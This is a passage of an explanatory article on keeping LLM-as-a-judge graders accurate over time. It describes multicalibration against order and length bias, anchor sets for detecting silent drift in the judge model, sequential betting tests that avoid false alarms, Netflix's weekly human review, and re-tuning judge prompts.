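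The method, multicalibration, aims to make the judge's confidence match human preferences within many overlapping groups at once. A program learns the corrections from human labels, the judge's confidence and a numerical representation of the two answers. It can find some groups without being given them, so nobody has to list every bias in advance.

On five datasets, the method reduced errors linked to answer order by a median of 64%, to length by 60%, and to the judge's own model family by 46%. The judge's accuracy also rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average. Naming the groups explicitly cut the remaining length errors by about a third.

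The datasets had between 709 and 73,900 comparisons, and the method worked less well on the small ones. On the smallest, two of the simpler methods were about as accurate. A team with 200 labels could probably correct for one or two obvious groups at most.

For a new bot that writes longer answers, a correction by length could remain valid if the judge treats long answers from both bots alike. It would fail if the new bot made a new kind of mistake. The paper tested the method on held-out questions from the same datasets, so it doesn't show how well the corrections carry over to a new model. According to the paper, the guarantees are also weaker for rare groups, and groups missing from the calibration data may get no protection.

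### New kinds of input and revised criteria

If the shop starts selling gift cards, its labels on questions about clothes remain useful for those questions. But the judge needs a separate test on gift cards, because a good overall result can hide a bad one on a small category. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) found that several judges' confidence looked fairly reliable when all subject areas were combined but was off within individual areas. The difference in accuracy between two areas also did little to predict whether recalibration would help.

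Revising the criteria can change the labels. Suppose the shop decides that a correct answer must also explain that the 30 days start at delivery. A stricter rule can't make a wrong answer right, so the 20 answers marked incorrect keep their labels, and staff have to reread only the 180 marked correct. If the shop had relaxed its criteria, staff would reread the 20 instead. If the new criteria are stricter in some ways and looser in others, staff have to reread both groups. The judge then grades the set again with the new criteria in its prompt.

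An entirely new criterion, such as politeness, needs new labels. For scores from 1 to 5, *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) suggests starting with a simple linear correction for each new set of criteria. In its tests, this correction gave a better distribution of scores than a more flexible method when there were 100 human-scored examples. With 1,500 examples, the flexible method was better on every measure.

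### How an anchor set works

A team can plan a check when it replaces the judge itself. It can't do so when the provider changes the model without notice, and a fall in the bot's scores could then mean either a worse bot or a harsher judge. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses an anchor set to tell these apart:

1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside a batch of outputs with human labels.
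2. The judge grades the whole batch. The average gap between its scores and the human labels is the baseline.
3. After every fifth live output, the current judge grades one anchor again, chosen at random.
4. A program compares the new gap with the baseline and raises an anchor alarm once there is enough evidence of a change.
5. A separate program follows the judge's scores on live outputs and raises a product alarm if they fall.

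A change in the bot can affect only the live scores, whereas a change in the judge can affect the anchors too. This leads to a simple rule for attributing alarms, with a waiting period of, say, 300 live outputs:

| Anchor alarm | Product alarm | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Neither |
| Yes | No | The judge |
| No, even after the waiting period | Yes | The product |
| Yes, before the product alarm or within the waiting period after it | Yes | The judge |
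| Yes, but only after the waiting period | Yes | The product |

The waiting period is there because a harsher judge can trigger the product alarm before enough anchors have been regraded. If the judge and the bot both get worse, the rule flags only the judge. The team must then recalibrate the judge before assessing the bot.

Yitao Li tested the method on human-rated chatbot responses. Each run had 1,200 outputs, and the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash after the first 300. With 200 anchors, the method detected this silent change in all 60 runs, typically about 500 outputs later. A shop with 1,000 conversations a day would take about half a day to produce that many. A separate comparison in the paper gives a detection rate of 97%, probably because two of the alarms came before the change.

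Detection depends heavily on how many anchors there are and how often the judge grades them. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 outputs, the method detected the change in 4 of 60 runs. On a second dataset of summaries, the larger set-up detected it in 50 of 60 runs.

None of these runs wrongly attributed the change to the product, but this was an easy test because the new judge was more lenient and the product alarm reacts only to falling scores. In a harder test, the original judge used a stricter prompt, and the product also got worse in half the runs. The rule correctly identified the judge as having changed in 110 of 120 runs on the chatbot responses and in all 120 on the summaries. With a waiting period of 50 outputs instead of 300, it was right in only 91 of the 120 chatbot runs.

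### Why repeated testing causes false alarms

A common way to monitor a judge is to run a statistical test on its recent results whenever a new result arrives. Yitao Li tried this with a z-test, which checks whether the recent average differs from the baseline by more than chance would usually explain. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the chatbot runs in which nothing had changed.

A test at the usual 5% level has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm each time it runs. That is acceptable for a single test, but a monitor that tests after every result has hundreds of chances to raise one. With 27 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75%. The judge graded an anchor about 240 times in each run. The false-alarm rate would have been even closer to 100% if successive tests had not shared most of their data.

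Yitao Li's method avoids this by treating the evidence as a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets before each check that the judge has become more lenient. If *g* is the new gap between the judge's score and the human label, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *g*₀ is the baseline, the check multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(*g* − *g*₀),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results only. A second series bets that the judge has become harsher.

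If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the stake doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100, however long monitoring continues. The test on chatbot responses used ten series of bets, one for each direction on each of five criteria, so the total probability of a false alarm was at most 10%, and in the experiment it was 3%.

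An older method, the Page–Hinkley test, also kept false alarms low, at 8%, but it detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of runs on the chatbot responses.

A smaller anchor set can still catch obvious problems. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had every judge score the same 12 essays at three points during a study. All 12 requests to one model failed, which revealed that its provider had withdrawn it. Twelve essays are probably too few to detect a slight change in a judge's strictness.

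### What anchors can't show

Anchors show whether the judge still grades old outputs as it did before, but not whether it grades new kinds of output well. Jiapeng Li makes this point about new agent versions, and it also applies to new kinds of input.

Suppose the shop's anchors are all about clothes and electronics, and customers start asking about gift cards. The judge lacks the rules for gift cards and accepts most of the bot's wrong answers about them. Neither the anchor alarm nor the product alarm goes off, because the judge's verdicts on the anchors stay the same and its scores on live answers stay high. Someone would have to check answers about gift cards to discover the problem.

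Adding labelled answers about gift cards to the anchor set helps the team detect later changes in how the judge grades them. The team then has to calculate a new baseline. A change in grading on only one topic is harder to detect with a mixed anchor set, because the judge's grades for most of the anchors won't change.

### Weekly human review

Regularly labelling new outputs covers what anchors miss. Netflix does this with the weekly sample of about 300 texts described in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*. Each text explains why Netflix recommends a title. At least three people label it, and the majority verdict is the ground truth.

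Netflix scores both the judge and each person against the majority. The judge triggers an alert if it scores more than two standard deviations below the people's average on any measure. Suppose three people have specificities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. Their average is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the judge triggers an alert if its specificity is below 0.80.

The limit falls in difficult weeks, when people also disagree more. But it can become very loose. If the three people scored 0.98, 0.80 and 0.74, the judge would need only 0.59, so a team using this rule should probably set a fixed minimum as well. Each person's own vote also counts towards the majority, which inflates people's scores somewhat relative to the judge's and makes the limit stricter.

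Netflix applies the same rule separately to newly added titles. This is a sensible precaution, but small groups give imprecise results. If a week's sample had 30 bad texts and the judge caught 80% of them, the margin of error would be about ±14 points. Combining several weeks would narrow the margin but slow the response.

During a five-week test with tens of millions of users, the judge never triggered an alert. The test was too short to show how well the system handles slow changes, and no alert at Netflix has yet led to re-tuning in live use.

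The weekly reading was useful even without an alert. Reviewers found comparisons between stand-up specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultural contexts. They also found texts that met every required criterion but were still confusing. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's experts revise the labelling guidelines and re-tune the judge to match. Agreement scores alone could easily miss these problems, because a judge and its human labellers can agree perfectly while following incomplete guidelines.

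### Re-tuning the judge's prompt

Once a check shows that the judge has drifted, a team can use the new labels to improve the judge's prompt. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested a program that does this repeatedly. Their judges scored turns in German and English shopping conversations from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. Each run had 500 turns, and the program re-tuned the prompt at six points using the human scores seen so far.

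The mix of scores changed abruptly after turn 214, while the judge model stayed the same. The table shows how much re-tuning reduced the judge's average error compared with the original prompt, for GPT-5.4-nano in runs that began with mostly low scores. A negative number means re-tuning made the judge worse.

| What the program re-tuned | Before the change | Just after the change | After the next re-tuning | Last 83 turns |
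|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring criteria, small search | 54% | −8% | −4% | 32% |
| Scoring criteria, medium search | 58% | −12% | 11% | 25% |
| Instructions, then examples | 51% | 21% | 26% | 27% |

All three versions had roughly halved the error before the change. After it, two did worse than the unmodified prompt, and one was still slightly worse after another round of re-tuning. Kleinkop and colleagues think the prompts may have become too specialised to the earlier cases, although they didn't test this directly. All three recovered by the end, but not to their earlier level.

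Re-tuning as soon as errors rose worked better than re-tuning on a fixed schedule in most of the settings tested. With the medium search, the average error was 0.47 points when the program monitored the last 20 turns, compared with 0.53 on the fixed schedule. Responding to errors also meant re-tuning more often, which costs more.

These figures come from one dataset, with only three runs per condition. The program also received an accurate human score immediately after every turn, which would be impractical in production. With fewer and later labels, a re-tuned prompt would probably take longer to recover.

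The shop should therefore adopt a new prompt only if it beats the old one on labelled outputs, both older and recent, that were not used for tuning. Testing only on recent outputs could miss a drop in accuracy on cases that will return, such as questions about Christmas gifts. The shop should also read the answers that only the old prompt graded correctly, since average accuracy can improve despite a serious new error. Netflix requires a manual review before a re-tuned judge goes live and keeps the previous version so it can switch back.
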